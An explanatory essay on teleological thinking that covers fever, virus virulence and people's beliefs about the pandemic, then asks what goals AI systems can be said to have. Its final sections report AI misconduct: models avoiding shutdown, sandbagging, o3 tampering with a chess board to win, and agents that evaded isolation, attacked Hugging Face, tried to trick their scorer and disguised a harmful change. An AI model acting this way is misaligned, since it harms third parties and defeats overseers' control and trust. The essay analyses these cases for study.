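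2. These proteins make cells in and around the brain's blood vessels produce prostaglandin E2, which acts on the hypothalamus and raises the set point, as *The multifaceted impact of stress on immune function* describes.
3. Suppose the new set point is 39 °C and the patient is still at 37 °C. The patient is now two degrees too cold, and so feels chilly, shivers and looks for a blanket. Blood vessels in the skin narrow, which keeps heat in.
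4. At 39 °C the gap has closed and the shivering stops.
5. When the signals fade, the set point drops back to 37 °C. The patient is now two degrees too hot and sweats. *New Insights into the Role of Glutathione in the Mechanism of Fever* gives the same account of chills and sweating.

In heatstroke the set point doesn't rise. The body sweats to get back to 37 °C but can't lose heat fast enough. Ibuprofen lowers a fever by blocking the production of prostaglandins, which raise the set point, so it is useless against heatstroke. Saying that the body is trying to get hotter is therefore helpful for describing a fever but false for heatstroke, even though body temperature may be the same in both.

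Fever also passes the obstacle test. A feverish person shivers more without a blanket and less in a hot bath. Lizards, which depend on their surroundings for heat, raise their temperature by moving somewhere warmer. *Fever in the Lizard Dipsosaurus dorsalis* (Vaughn, Bernheim and Kluger, 1974) describes how this desert species regulates its temperature by moving back and forth in a chamber with one end at room temperature and the other hot enough to kill it. After an injection of bacteria, the lizard keeps itself about two degrees warmer than usual.

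### Whether a fever helps the patient

A body can raise its temperature without benefiting from it. In *Fever and survival* (1975), Matthew Kluger and colleagues tested whether a higher temperature helps infected lizards. They injected lizards with live bacteria and kept them at 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, with 38 °C as the neutral temperature. Lizards survived significantly more often in the warmer enclosures. *Should we treat fever in critically ill patients?*, a later review of trials in humans, reports that lizards kept at 42 °C survived, while all those at 34 °C died.

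The experimenters had chosen these temperatures, so the next step was to interfere with a fever the animals produced themselves. In *Fever* (1976), Harry Bernheim and Kluger gave twelve infected lizards sodium salicylate, a relative of aspirin. Five still warmed up by at least 0.6 °C, and all five survived the week. The other seven had no fever and died within three days. If fever and survival were unrelated, the chance of a match this exact would be 1 in 792. But all twelve had received the drug, and the experimenters did not choose at random which lizards would have a fever. Lizards that were already dying may have been too weak to walk to the heat.

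Warmth might help by limiting the number of bacteria. In *Effects of fever on host defense mechanisms after infection*, Bernheim, Bodel and colleagues (1978) found that six to twelve hours after infection, lizards at 41 °C had 10 to 100 times fewer bacteria in their tissues than cooler lizards. They noted that nobody had yet shown a benefit in mammals.

Experiments on other animals since then have had mixed results. In a study of mice with infected abdomens, all those with a body temperature of 37.5 °C died, while half of those at 39.7 °C survived. *Thermoregulation and survival during sepsis* reported the opposite in rats whose intestines had been punctured to let bacteria leak out. In a room at 28 °C, only 40 per cent of rats with seven punctures and 20 per cent of those with ten were alive after twelve hours, and every rat that died had run a higher fever than any survivor. In a room at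 22 °C, no rat died in that time, however many punctures it had. The sickest rats might simply have had the highest fevers, but severity can't explain the difference between the two rooms. Twelve hours is too short to show how many rats would have recovered.

The length of a fever may matter too. In *Trade-Offs among Immune Mechanisms*, about half of the infected caterpillars allowed a four-hour fever survived, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of those without a fever. Fevers of two, six or 24 hours made no significant difference. There may be a best length, but one positive result from four tested lengths could also be luck.

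Several groups have run randomised trials in patients, mostly people in hospital with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

- Zhang (2015), in *Antipyretic Therapy in Critically Ill Patients with Established Sepsis*, combined six trials with 819 patients. Treating the fever multiplied the odds of death by 1.02, which is almost no change. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 2.05, so treatment could have halved the odds or doubled them. Zhang calculated that a firm answer would take 2,582 patients.
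- The 2024 edition of *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* combines four trials with 1,236 patients. There were 43 more deaths per 1,000 patients with treatment, but the interval ran from 48 fewer to 174 more. The guideline panel suggests not treating fever in sepsis, and marks this as a weak recommendation.
- *Let fever do its job* describes two trials in which doctors cooled patients with meningitis or septic shock. Both stopped early because more of the cooled patients were dying. These doctors were cooling patients to below normal temperature, though, which is a bigger change than removing a fever.

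Tilanus and Villamil (2025), in *Fever in Sepsis Revisited*, add that observational studies link attempts to lower temperature with more deaths. This is weaker evidence than the trials, because doctors may be quicker to treat fevers in the sickest patients. Lowering a fever has not been shown to affect whether very sick patients survive. Antibiotics may do for them what a fever does for an infected lizard. We can learn little from the trials about what a fever does for someone at home with flu, whose situation is different.

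### Nesse's smoke detector

Even if fever evolved as a defence, people can take ibuprofen with little apparent harm. In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse offers an explanation that he also applies to pain, vomiting, coughing and anxiety. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they make toast because they want it to go off in every real fire. Similarly, a bodily defence that puts little strain on the body and prevents something disastrous should respond to weak signs of danger. Many of its responses will then be unnecessary, and blocking those should do little harm.

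Nesse's example works like Guthrie's bear and boulder, but it explains a reflex rather than a belief. Running away from a noise that may be a lion uses 100 calories, and an attack would do harm equal to 10,000 calories. If running gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is greater than 1 per cent (100 ÷ 10,000).

Nesse concludes that 99 per cent of such responses will be false alarms. That is true of noises that signal a lion exactly one time in 100. An animal that also runs from growls, which are better evidence of a lion, will have a lower share of false alarms. The threshold also depends on how well the defence works. If running prevented only half the harm, it would save 5,000 calories and be worth doing only if the chance of a lion was above 2 per cent.

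On this account, a person can vomit after a good meal even though the defence is working properly. Saying "the body is trying to protect itself" fairly describes how the reflex evolved, but wrongly suggests that something was wrong with the meal. Blocking a defence is usually safe because the defence was probably unnecessary that time, or stronger than it needed to be. Occasionally it is disastrous, and Nesse mentions patients who develop pneumonia after surgery because drugs have suppressed their cough too much.

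The principle is hard to test with drug trials because it is consistent with their results whether or not blocking a defence does harm. Researchers would have to estimate separately how much a fever burdens the body and how much harm it prevents, then check whether fevers start at about the point the formula predicts.

### When the defence causes the disease

Patients with autoimmune disease often do better when doctors suppress the body's responses, contrary to what we would expect if the body were always trying to heal. In type 1 diabetes, immune cells destroy the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. Kevan Herold and colleagues gave a two-week course of teplizumab, an antibody that dampens this attack, to high-risk relatives of people with the disease. In their 2019 report on 76 participants, half of the treated group had developed diabetes after about four years, compared with about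 two years in the placebo group. The immune system still has the selected function of defending the body, just as a deformed heart still has the function of pumping, but its attack on the pancreas isn't an attempt at healing.

Sepsis is harder to describe, because there is a real infection to fight. Doctors now define it as organ failure caused by a badly regulated response to infection, so the response is part of the danger. Whether doctors should suppress such a response can depend on the stage of the illness. In 2020 the British RECOVERY trial tested dexamethasone, a steroid that reduces inflammation, in 6,425 people in hospital with COVID-19.

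| Patients at the start of the trial | Died within 28 days, usual care | Died within 28 days, with dexamethasone |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| Receiving oxygen only | 26.2% | 23.3% |
| Receiving no oxygen | 14.0% | 17.8% |

The drug saved lives among the sickest patients. Among those who didn't need oxygen, it gave no benefit and may have done harm, although the apparent harm could be due to chance. "The body is trying to heal" applies equally to the patients in all three rows, so a doctor couldn't have used it to decide who should get the drug.

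### How a virus comes to look as if it wants to spread

A virus particle does nothing until it enters a cell, where the cell's machinery copies it, sometimes with errors. Most errors make no difference or do damage, but a few produce variants that reach more new hosts. Those variants leave more copies, and after many rounds of infection they become the most common. Their traits then have selected functions, such as attaching to cells in the nose, and the virus seems to people to be designed to spread.

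The obstacle test has different results for a single virus particle and for a population of them. A particle blocked by an antibody has no other way into the cell. But if most people become immune to one variant, a variant their antibodies don't recognise may replace it. Newspapers will then say that the virus has found a way round, although the new variant arose from a chance copying error. So "the virus wants to spread" can help predict which variants will become common, but it is misleading about anything that would require the virus to look ahead.

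### Whether a virus must grow mild

One popular prediction does require the virus to look ahead. A virus that kills its host loses its home, people reason, so it can't want to do that and must become milder with time. Gupta (2023), in *Evolution of pathogen virulence*, observes that people tacitly accepted this during the COVID-19 pandemic. The idea is an old one. Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023), in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, trace it to the American scientist Theobald Smith and show what it assumes. In a simple model of an epidemic, the number of people whom each patient infects, when everyone is still susceptible, is

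R₀ = β ÷ (γ + δ)

where β is the number of people a patient infects per day, γ is the daily rate of recovery and δ is the daily rate of death from the infection. If these three quantities are independent, a lower death rate always means more infections, because patients stay infectious for longer. Selection would then bring deaths down to zero.

In 1982 Roy Anderson and Robert May objected that the harm a virus does is usually linked to how easily it spreads and how long an infection lasts. A virus that makes more copies tends to do more damage, but it may also be easier to catch or take longer to clear. In an invented example, the recovery rate is 0.1 per day, and each tenfold rise in the death rate roughly triples the number of people a patient infects per day.

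| Strain | Death rate per day (δ) | Infected per day (β) | Average days infectious | R₀ | Patients who die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.01 | 0.126 | 9.1 | 1.15 | 9% |
| Medium | 0.1 | 0.400 | 5.0 | 2.00 | 50% |
| Severe | 1.0 | 1.265 | 0.9 | 1.15 | 91% |

The medium strain spreads best, although it kills half its hosts. The virus would evolve to be milder if an outbreak began with the severe strain, and deadlier if it began with the mild one. The trade-off theory of virulence predicts this change towards whatever level of virulence spreads best.

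Kun and colleagues warn that the theory rests on many assumptions, and that the evidence for the central one is thin. A review that combined nine studies found roughly the expected relation between virulence and transmission, but the relation wasn't statistically significant. The theory also depends on death cutting short the time in which a patient can infect others, which is hardly true of COVID-19. As *Assessing the risk of vaccine-driven virulence evolution in SARS-CoV-2* explains, people are infectious before they have symptoms, and those who die usually do so several weeks after infection. The extra deaths from a more lethal variant would therefore reduce its spread very little.

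Other diseases have become more virulent in some cases and less in others. HIV became less virulent in Uganda, stayed the same in Switzerland, and became more virulent in Italy, the United States and the Netherlands. Smallpox grew deadlier over the centuries. Marek's disease, a viral disease of poultry, was once mild. Farmers then began using a vaccine that prevents symptoms but not transmission, so strains that would have killed their hosts too fast to spread could survive.

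### Myxoma virus in rabbits

The myxoma virus is the best-known case of a virus growing milder. It causes a harmless skin growth in its natural host, a South American rabbit, and a deadly disease in European rabbits. In 1950 Australian scientists released it to control the European rabbits that had overrun the country. Kerr, Liu and colleagues (2015) report in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* that the original strain killed about 99.8 per cent of infected rabbits, usually within two weeks, but that slightly weaker strains soon replaced it. For the next thirty years, the most common strains killed between 70 and 95 per cent of laboratory rabbits, and more slowly.

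Mosquitoes explain most of the change. They carry the virus on their mouthparts from one rabbit's skin to another's, so a strain spreads best if the skin stays full of virus for a long time. The original strain killed the rabbit too soon, and the immune system quickly controlled the weakest strains. Even here, a rabbit's recovery did not help the virus spread. In a later experiment that used fleas instead of mosquitoes, the best sources of virus were rabbits that stayed sick for several weeks and then died. Rabbits that recovered were poor sources, whichever strain they had.

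The rabbits also became more resistant. Each year for seven years, scientists infected young wild rabbits from near Lake Urana in New South Wales with the same strain. None of the rabbits had had the disease before, and the share that died fell from 90 to 26 per cent. The virus in these tests had not become milder, though a farmer who saw more rabbits recovering might have said that it had learned to be gentle.

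The rabbits' resistance then seems to have favoured stronger viruses. In Britain, strains that kill 95 to 99 per cent of laboratory rabbits made up nearly 36 per cent of samples by 1981. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) tested Australian viruses from 2012 to 2015. Three of the first five killed every fully susceptible rabbit within 13 days. The rabbits' immune systems collapsed and bacteria spread through their organs, which is not how the original strain had killed. Kerr and colleagues caution that their results aren't directly comparable with the old grades of virulence, but the results still go against the expectation that the virus would become milder as it adapted to its host.

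### What people believed about the coronavirus

*The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* (Roberts, Handley and Polito, 2024) reports a study of whether such beliefs change what people do in an epidemic. On 8 May 2020, during Britain's lockdown, the three psychologists, from Macquarie University, questioned 306 UK residents online and kept the answers of 289. About two thirds of the participants were women, and the average age was 36.

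The participants marked 28 purpose statements about nature true or false, such as "Rocks roll downhill in order to come to rest at the bottom". They rated seven purpose statements about the coronavirus from 0 to 6, including one that its goal is to make people sick. They also completed two questionnaires on anthropomorphism, one about whether things such as trees have minds and the other about experiences such as suspecting that a toy was in a bad mood. Finally, they answered questions about religious belief and trick questions like the one about Emily's father.

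The researchers measured how threatening people found the pandemic by asking for estimates, such as how many people in the UK would die of the virus in the next seven days. They measured uncertainty by asking for the lowest and highest plausible figures and taking the difference. Participants also rated how much they had changed their behaviour in nine ways, such as avoiding face-to-face contact. The table shows the correlations.

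| Belief | Threat | Uncertainty | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism (minds) | −0.17 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| Anthropomorphism (experiences) | −0.16 | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| Purposes in nature | −0.16 | −0.23 | 0.22 |
| Purposes of the coronavirus | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.30 |

People who saw minds and purposes in nature gave lower and narrower estimates, yet said they had changed their behaviour more. The researchers were surprised that beliefs about the coronavirus itself had no reliable link with threat or uncertainty. Those beliefs had the strongest correlation with behaviour, but at 0.30 it accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation. Religious belief had a correlation of 0.21 with behaviour, nearly as strong as that of belief in purposes in nature.

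Roberts and colleagues fitted a model in which the beliefs influence behaviour in two ways. The beliefs are directly linked to taking more precautions, but they also make the pandemic seem more predictable and so less threatening, and people who feel less threatened take fewer precautions. This indirect effect was weak, so people who held the beliefs more strongly still took more precautions overall. A model in which behaviour influences the beliefs fitted the data less well.

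The researchers write that the beliefs "shape" how people saw the pandemic, but a single survey cannot establish that. Their measures also allow more ordinary explanations. Someone who expects 10,000 deaths, give or take a fifth, has a range ten times as wide as someone who expects 1,000, give or take a fifth, so the measure of "uncertainty" partly measures "threat" as well. A low estimate might also be well informed. The ratings of coronavirus beliefs and of behaviour both ran from 0 to 6, and people who tend to give high ratings would score high on both, which could account for part of the strongest correlation in the table.

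It is also unclear how people interpreted the coronavirus statements. Most people accepted them, with a median rating of 4.47 out of 6. One was that the virus spreads "in order to infect new hosts", which a biologist might accept as a summary of natural selection. Roberts and colleagues think most people took it more literally, because those who agreed more also scored higher on anthropomorphism, but the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.19.

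An experiment could show whether changing the belief changes the behaviour. Jankowski, Sik and Job (*The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs*, 2025) looked for such an effect with a different belief, about whether the world is fixed or changeable. Across five online studies with 1,663 people, they found no support for a causal effect on attitudes to the pandemic or willingness to take precautions.

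### Talking to patients and the public

A doctor who tells a worried parent that a fever is the child's body fighting an infection summarizes the mechanism fairly, and the explanation may stop the parent from treating the fever when the child is comfortable. The same idea is dangerous if it persuades someone with signs of sepsis, such as confusion or fast breathing, to stay at home. It is also a bad reason to refuse a drug for an autoimmune disease. Patients who have learned that symptoms are the body's way of healing need to know that in their illness the immune system is doing the damage.

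Telling the public that "the virus wants to spread, so don't give it the chance" leads to sensible precautions, such as opening a window, which works whether or not the virus wants anything. But saying "it doesn't want to kill us" leads people to expect a milder virus and perhaps to put off a vaccination. Describing illness as a battle can also discourage prevention, because much of prevention consists of holding back rather than attacking. In experiments published in 2015, David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz found that people who read about cancer as an enemy to fight were less willing to limit things that raise their risk, such as drinking alcohol.

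## What this suggests about the goals people attribute to AI systems

People also attribute aims to computer programs. When an AI model keeps rewriting a piece of code until it passes a test, the programmer may say "the model wants a high score". Unlike a stone or a virus, the model can produce the sentence "I want to get this right".

### Four meanings of "the model wants a high score"

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models. Developers first train them to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and often train them further with rewards. In this later training, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the best ones more likely.

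The sentence may describe the developer's aim. A company wants its model to score well because customers compare results. This purpose is extrinsic, like a hammer's, and the company would still have it if the model did badly.

A goal that people attribute to an AI system may describe the quantity that the developer rewarded. The reward helps to explain why the model behaves as it does, much as natural selection explains why hearts pump, but the model need not pursue the reward. Once customers are using the model, there is usually no reward to pursue. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported an experiment in which a model's behaviour did not match the reward. They rewarded the model for reaching a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the model often ran past it to the end.

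The sentence may also describe goal-directed behavior, meaning that the model still gets a high score when someone blocks its usual way of getting one. Langosco's model showed goal-directed behavior, since it got past the hazards in levels it had never met, but this behavior took it to the end of the level rather than to the coin.

Finally, the speaker may mean that a state inside the model represents the goal and guides what the model does. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues looked for such a state in a small network that steered a virtual mouse through mazes towards cheese. They found eleven channels, or sets of internal values, that tracked the position of the cheese. They could partly redirect the mouse by changing these values, without moving the cheese. The network was far simpler than a language model, but the experiment shows what sort of evidence this claim needs.

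| What "wants a high score" refers to | What would show that it is true |
|---|---|
| The developer's aim | The company's plans and instructions |
| The rewarded quantity | Training records in which higher scores earned more reward |
| A pattern in behaviour | The model finds another way to a high score when someone blocks the usual one |
| A state inside the model | Changing the model's representation of how to score well changes what it does |

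### What people attribute to language models

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, tested whether a short description changes what people think language models are. In November 2024 they assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and explained which tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. All three videos lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion.

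Participants then rated from 1 to 7 the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers sorted the capacities into three groups according to which ratings tended to rise and fall together.

| Capacities | Average after the companion video | Average in the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| "Cognitive", such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
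| "Emotional", such as being self-aware | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| "Physiological" | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. Participants might have been repeating claims from the video, so the researchers left out the five capacities it mentioned, and the effect remained. They found the effect again in a second experiment in August 2025, with 604 people and ten of the capacities. The language models were the same whichever video people watched, so the half-point increase came from the description and isn't evidence about the models themselves.

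People who watched the machine video gave ratings no lower than those of people who watched nothing. If people project minds because they do not know the causes of things, as Spinoza thought, explaining the mechanism should have lowered the ratings, though a five-minute video may be too short for that. In the second experiment, the video did make participants less likely to rely on a model's self-contradictory answers.

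These experiments measured mental capacities, not goals. The closest item was "having intentions", which fell into the emotional group with "having free will" and "holding beliefs". People in the first experiment rated that group only 1.75 on average, so most of them largely denied that language models have such capacities. Nobody asked them what the models' intentions might be. Someone who answered 7 might have been thinking of a wish to be helpful or a plan to take over the world, and someone who answered 1 could still say, as shorthand, that a model wants a high score.

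Ratings of intentions were also more closely associated with ratings of self-awareness than with ratings of reasoning or computing. People often say that a plant wants light without attributing feelings to it, but when asked directly about a language model, they seem to take "intentions" to involve something like self-awareness.

Research on chatbots with human-like features has the same gap. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which found that such features have a small positive effect on users' social responses, including trust and rapport. But a user can trust a chatbot more without having any view about its goals.

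### Why fluent language is a poor sign of a goal

Until recently, almost anything that could hold an open-ended conversation was a person. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, suggests that people therefore assume, as a rule of thumb, that fluent, responsive language comes from a mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", after pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in clouds. Even the verb "says" in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker.

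The effect is older than language models. In the 1960s, users credited ELIZA, a chatbot that did little more than match patterns in what they typed, with understanding and empathy. Some philosophers think it is unfair to compare language models to ELIZA, because the impression of talking to someone soon wears off with ELIZA but lasts with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that a better performance might only make the illusion stronger. They accept that some language models display capacities that justify speaking "as if" they had goals, but treat whether the models really have intentions as a separate question.

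Language models also produce talk of goals themselves. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies from older versions of ChatGPT into 17 kinds of human-like behaviour. One is "intentionality and motivation", with the example "Alright, I need to approach this with care". The researchers chose half of their 2,000 replies because they contained words such as "I" and "you", and wrote further prompts to draw out human-like answers, so the collection can't show how common such remarks are. But a model that learned from human writing would produce them whether or not it had goals, because people often write this way.

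Capraro warns that similar output doesn't show a similar process behind it. But a system that works differently from a person may still have a goal. A torpedo, for example, homes in on a ship without anything like a sailor's brain.

### The ape-language comparison

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns against reading goals into AI systems. The paper examines claims that language models "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. It compares the research behind these claims with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

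Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She seemed to have invented a name, but nobody had worked out how often such apt pairs would turn up by chance. Herb Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would learn language, and he recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. Nim's famous sentence of 16 signs was a string of repeated requests for an orange, with no grammar. Terrace concluded that Nim might have learned only to keep signing until the food came.

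Under Terrace's plainer explanation, Nim wasn't using grammar, but he still had a goal, since he presumably did want the orange. The history therefore better supports caution about reading too much into an animal's behaviour than the conclusion that nothing lay behind it. Summerfield and colleagues argue that many studies of scheming in AI failed to rule out a plainer explanation. They don't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

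According to a widely repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 decided to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf. The prompts are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

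In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. This shows that models can follow such an instruction, but it isn't evidence that they would underperform for reasons of their own.

Other studies gave a model two conflicting instructions, for example to get as many answers right as possible and to shut itself down. Some models avoided shutting down in some runs, which sounds like a wish to survive. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, in which researchers tell the model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. The conflict is enough to explain the behavior if the model disobeys just as often over desserts, but not if it disobeys more often when told to shut down.

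They also compare a language model to an actor. Someone who plays a gangster convincingly hasn't shown any desire to hurt people, and the performance doesn't predict how the actor will behave offstage. Many of the experiments had asked models to play an assistant in an invented company and left them few ethical ways to reach their assigned goal.

### Agents that find another way

An AI agent is a model that can act as well as write, for example by running commands on a computer and using the results to choose its next step. An agent asked to fix a program may download software that nobody mentioned, because the repair requires it. A programmer who expects the agent to do whatever gets the program working can predict this without knowing the network's internal values. The intentional stance is therefore useful for predicting what an agent will do, as it is for a chess computer but not for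 a stone.

Summerfield and colleagues accept one result that looks much like passing an obstacle test. Researchers set models to play against Stockfish, a powerful chess program, and OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games. With Stockfish blocking the usual route to a win, o3 mostly tried one that didn't depend on playing better. The description "it is trying to win" covers both the ordinary moves and the tampering, which "it is trying to play good chess" would leave out.

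The same study shows how loosely researchers can apply such a test. They counted a merely unexpected move as a possible attempt to confuse Stockfish, although it might just have been a bad move. The model DeepSeek R1 rewrote the board 8 per cent of the time.

### A measure of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They define a thing as goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has a certain goal helps predict what it does. Their example is a mouse that is equally likely to have cheese on its left or its right.

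1. Choose a possible goal, such as getting the cheese.
2. Work out how a mouse with this goal would behave at each level of competence, assuming that it is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Find the level of competence that best predicts the real mouse.
4. Calculate how much better this prediction is than a guess that gives every option the same chance.

In the calculation, a prediction's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. An even guess scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 if the mouse always went to the cheese, and 0 if it moved at random.

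If we replace the mouse with a marble on a floor that slopes to the left, the marble's score depends on where the experimenter puts the cheese.

| What moves | Where the cheese is | How often it reaches the cheese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that always goes to the cheese | Left or right, equally often | 100% | 0.69 |
| Mouse that usually goes to the cheese | Left or right, equally often | 80% | 0.19 |
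| Mouse that moves at random | Left or right, equally often | 50% | 0 |
| Marble that always rolls left | Always left | 100% | 0.69 |
| Marble that always rolls left | Left or right, equally often | 50% | 0 |

If the cheese never moves, a marble that always rolls towards it scores as well as the best mouse, because the formula only compares "it wants the cheese" with random guessing. Testing whether the marble has that goal requires a comparison with "it rolls downhill", and the two explanations predict different behaviour only if the cheese is moved. A high score for an AI system therefore means little unless the tests include situations in which the supposed goal and a simpler rule lead to different behaviour.

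A single score on this measure has other limits. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the formula measures how far the result departs from chance in either direction. Longer tasks allow higher scores, up to 6.93 for ten left-or-right choices. MacDermott and colleagues also extend the method to cases where nobody knows the goal, such as a video recommender that may be changing its users' tastes. The calculation then searches a set of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour.

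Other researchers have tried to include the simpler rule directly. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a method that Orseau and colleagues published in 2018. The method calculates the probability that a system is an "agent" with a goal rather than just a "device". They tested it only in small artificial worlds made of squares.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such method measures anything objective, because a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system, and a researcher has to choose the model. The paper is right that this choice matters, since a researcher who never considers that the floor might slope will not discover that it does. But once researchers have agreed on the possible goals and the situations to test, the marble in the last row scores 0 no matter who calculates it. A video changed the ratings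 that Chen and colleagues collected, but showing the researchers a video about friendly marbles would not change the marble's score.

### Choosing between two motives

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program by using one particular weakness, and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. The test's developers meant every program to be breakable that way, but they estimate that 30 to 40 per cent are not. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

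METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why the agents did it. Two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of what agents had done and the reasoning they had written as they worked. The two possible motives were to steal solutions to the tasks and to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to trick it.

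The investigators had AI reviewers label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. The reviewers labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for around 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent. METR didn't have time to check the labels in detail and warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's record either to copy the answer or to see how the scorer had treated it.

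The agents' earlier actions are better evidence of their goals than the labels. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task without breaking into the practice program. If they had wanted only the data, they could have handed it in and stopped, but many carried on for days. In their written reasoning, they described a scorer that would read the record of their actions and reject data obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to alter the practice programs, the records or the scoring.

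OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the data alone would have earned full marks. The agents got the idea of a stricter scorer from a published paper about the test. They acted according to this mistaken description rather than the actual rule, which is hard to explain unless something in them represented what they had to do to pass. Their behaviour doesn't show how the network stores that information, or that failing would have bothered them.

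Some of the plainer explanations that Summerfield and colleagues ask for fit this case poorly. Nobody had told these agents to play a villain, and their instructions ruled out other ways of getting the data. They had not misunderstood the task either, since many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside it and then continued. Following instructions may still be part of the explanation, because agents gave each other assignments and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained them to work together in certain cases. There was also no comparison group of similar agents with only solvable tasks.

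"The model wants a high score" doesn't explain everything these agents did, either. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt, to give the others information about the scorer. Many of these agents had already given up on scoring well themselves, but one with a very large budget left hesitated before agreeing to sacrifice its attempt. Another agent dropped a risky experiment after estimating that the experiment was more likely to spoil the agent's own result than to help. Anyone predicting such choices needs to count helping the group as a goal of at least some agents.

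The motive people attribute to the agents affects which precautions seem useful. If the agents' goal was mainly to get solutions, keeping solutions off other companies' computers would remove much of the reason for an attack. If it was mainly to learn how to satisfy the scorer, that precaution would do little, and removing the impossible tasks would be more useful.

### Overlooking a purpose

The TaskRabbit story attributed to GPT-4 a plan that had come at least partly from a researcher. In METR's investigation, an AI reviewer made the opposite mistake. One agent had submitted a harmful change to files at Hugging Face with a description that made it look like a routine check, and the reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer then said that the first might have made the behaviour sound more worrying than it was, because other agents had approved it. METR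 found no specific evidence that either reviewer meant to mislead, but it noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it used for reviewing, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Around 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

Knowing how a system works makes people more likely to overlook a purpose in what it does. "It is only predicting the next word" is a fair short description of how a language model produces text, but it can be true while an agent is also pursuing a result. Similarly, the hormone auxin makes a shoot bend, and the shoot still corrects its course when someone turns the pot. Someone who relied only on the description of the mechanism would have had no reason to expect agents that already had the data to spend days trying to get around a scorer.

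A developer who mistakes the effect of a prompt for a model's plan may look for a flaw in the model when the flaw is in the experiment. Overlooking a real plan can leave a loophole open, and a capable agent may find it again. Developers can take precautions without knowing whether the model had a plan, just as Guthrie's walker can step round a possible bear without believing it is one.

### What the human tendency can show

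People's tendency to see aims in triangles, alarm clocks and the sea may explain why they attribute goals to AI systems, but explaining a belief doesn't refute it. The tendency makes people's impressions weaker evidence, but it doesn't weaken the result of a test, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 AI systems pursue some result in a goal-directed way, and that people get the impression of a goal just as often from the other 80. The impression is then not evidence of a goal, because a system that gives it is still only 20 per cent likely to be goal-directed. Now suppose a test blocks the usual way to the result, and that 16 of the 20 goal-directed systems pass it, along with 8 of the other 80. Of the 24 systems that pass, 16 are goal-directed, or two thirds. That figure stays the same however strongly people feel that all 100 systems have goals.

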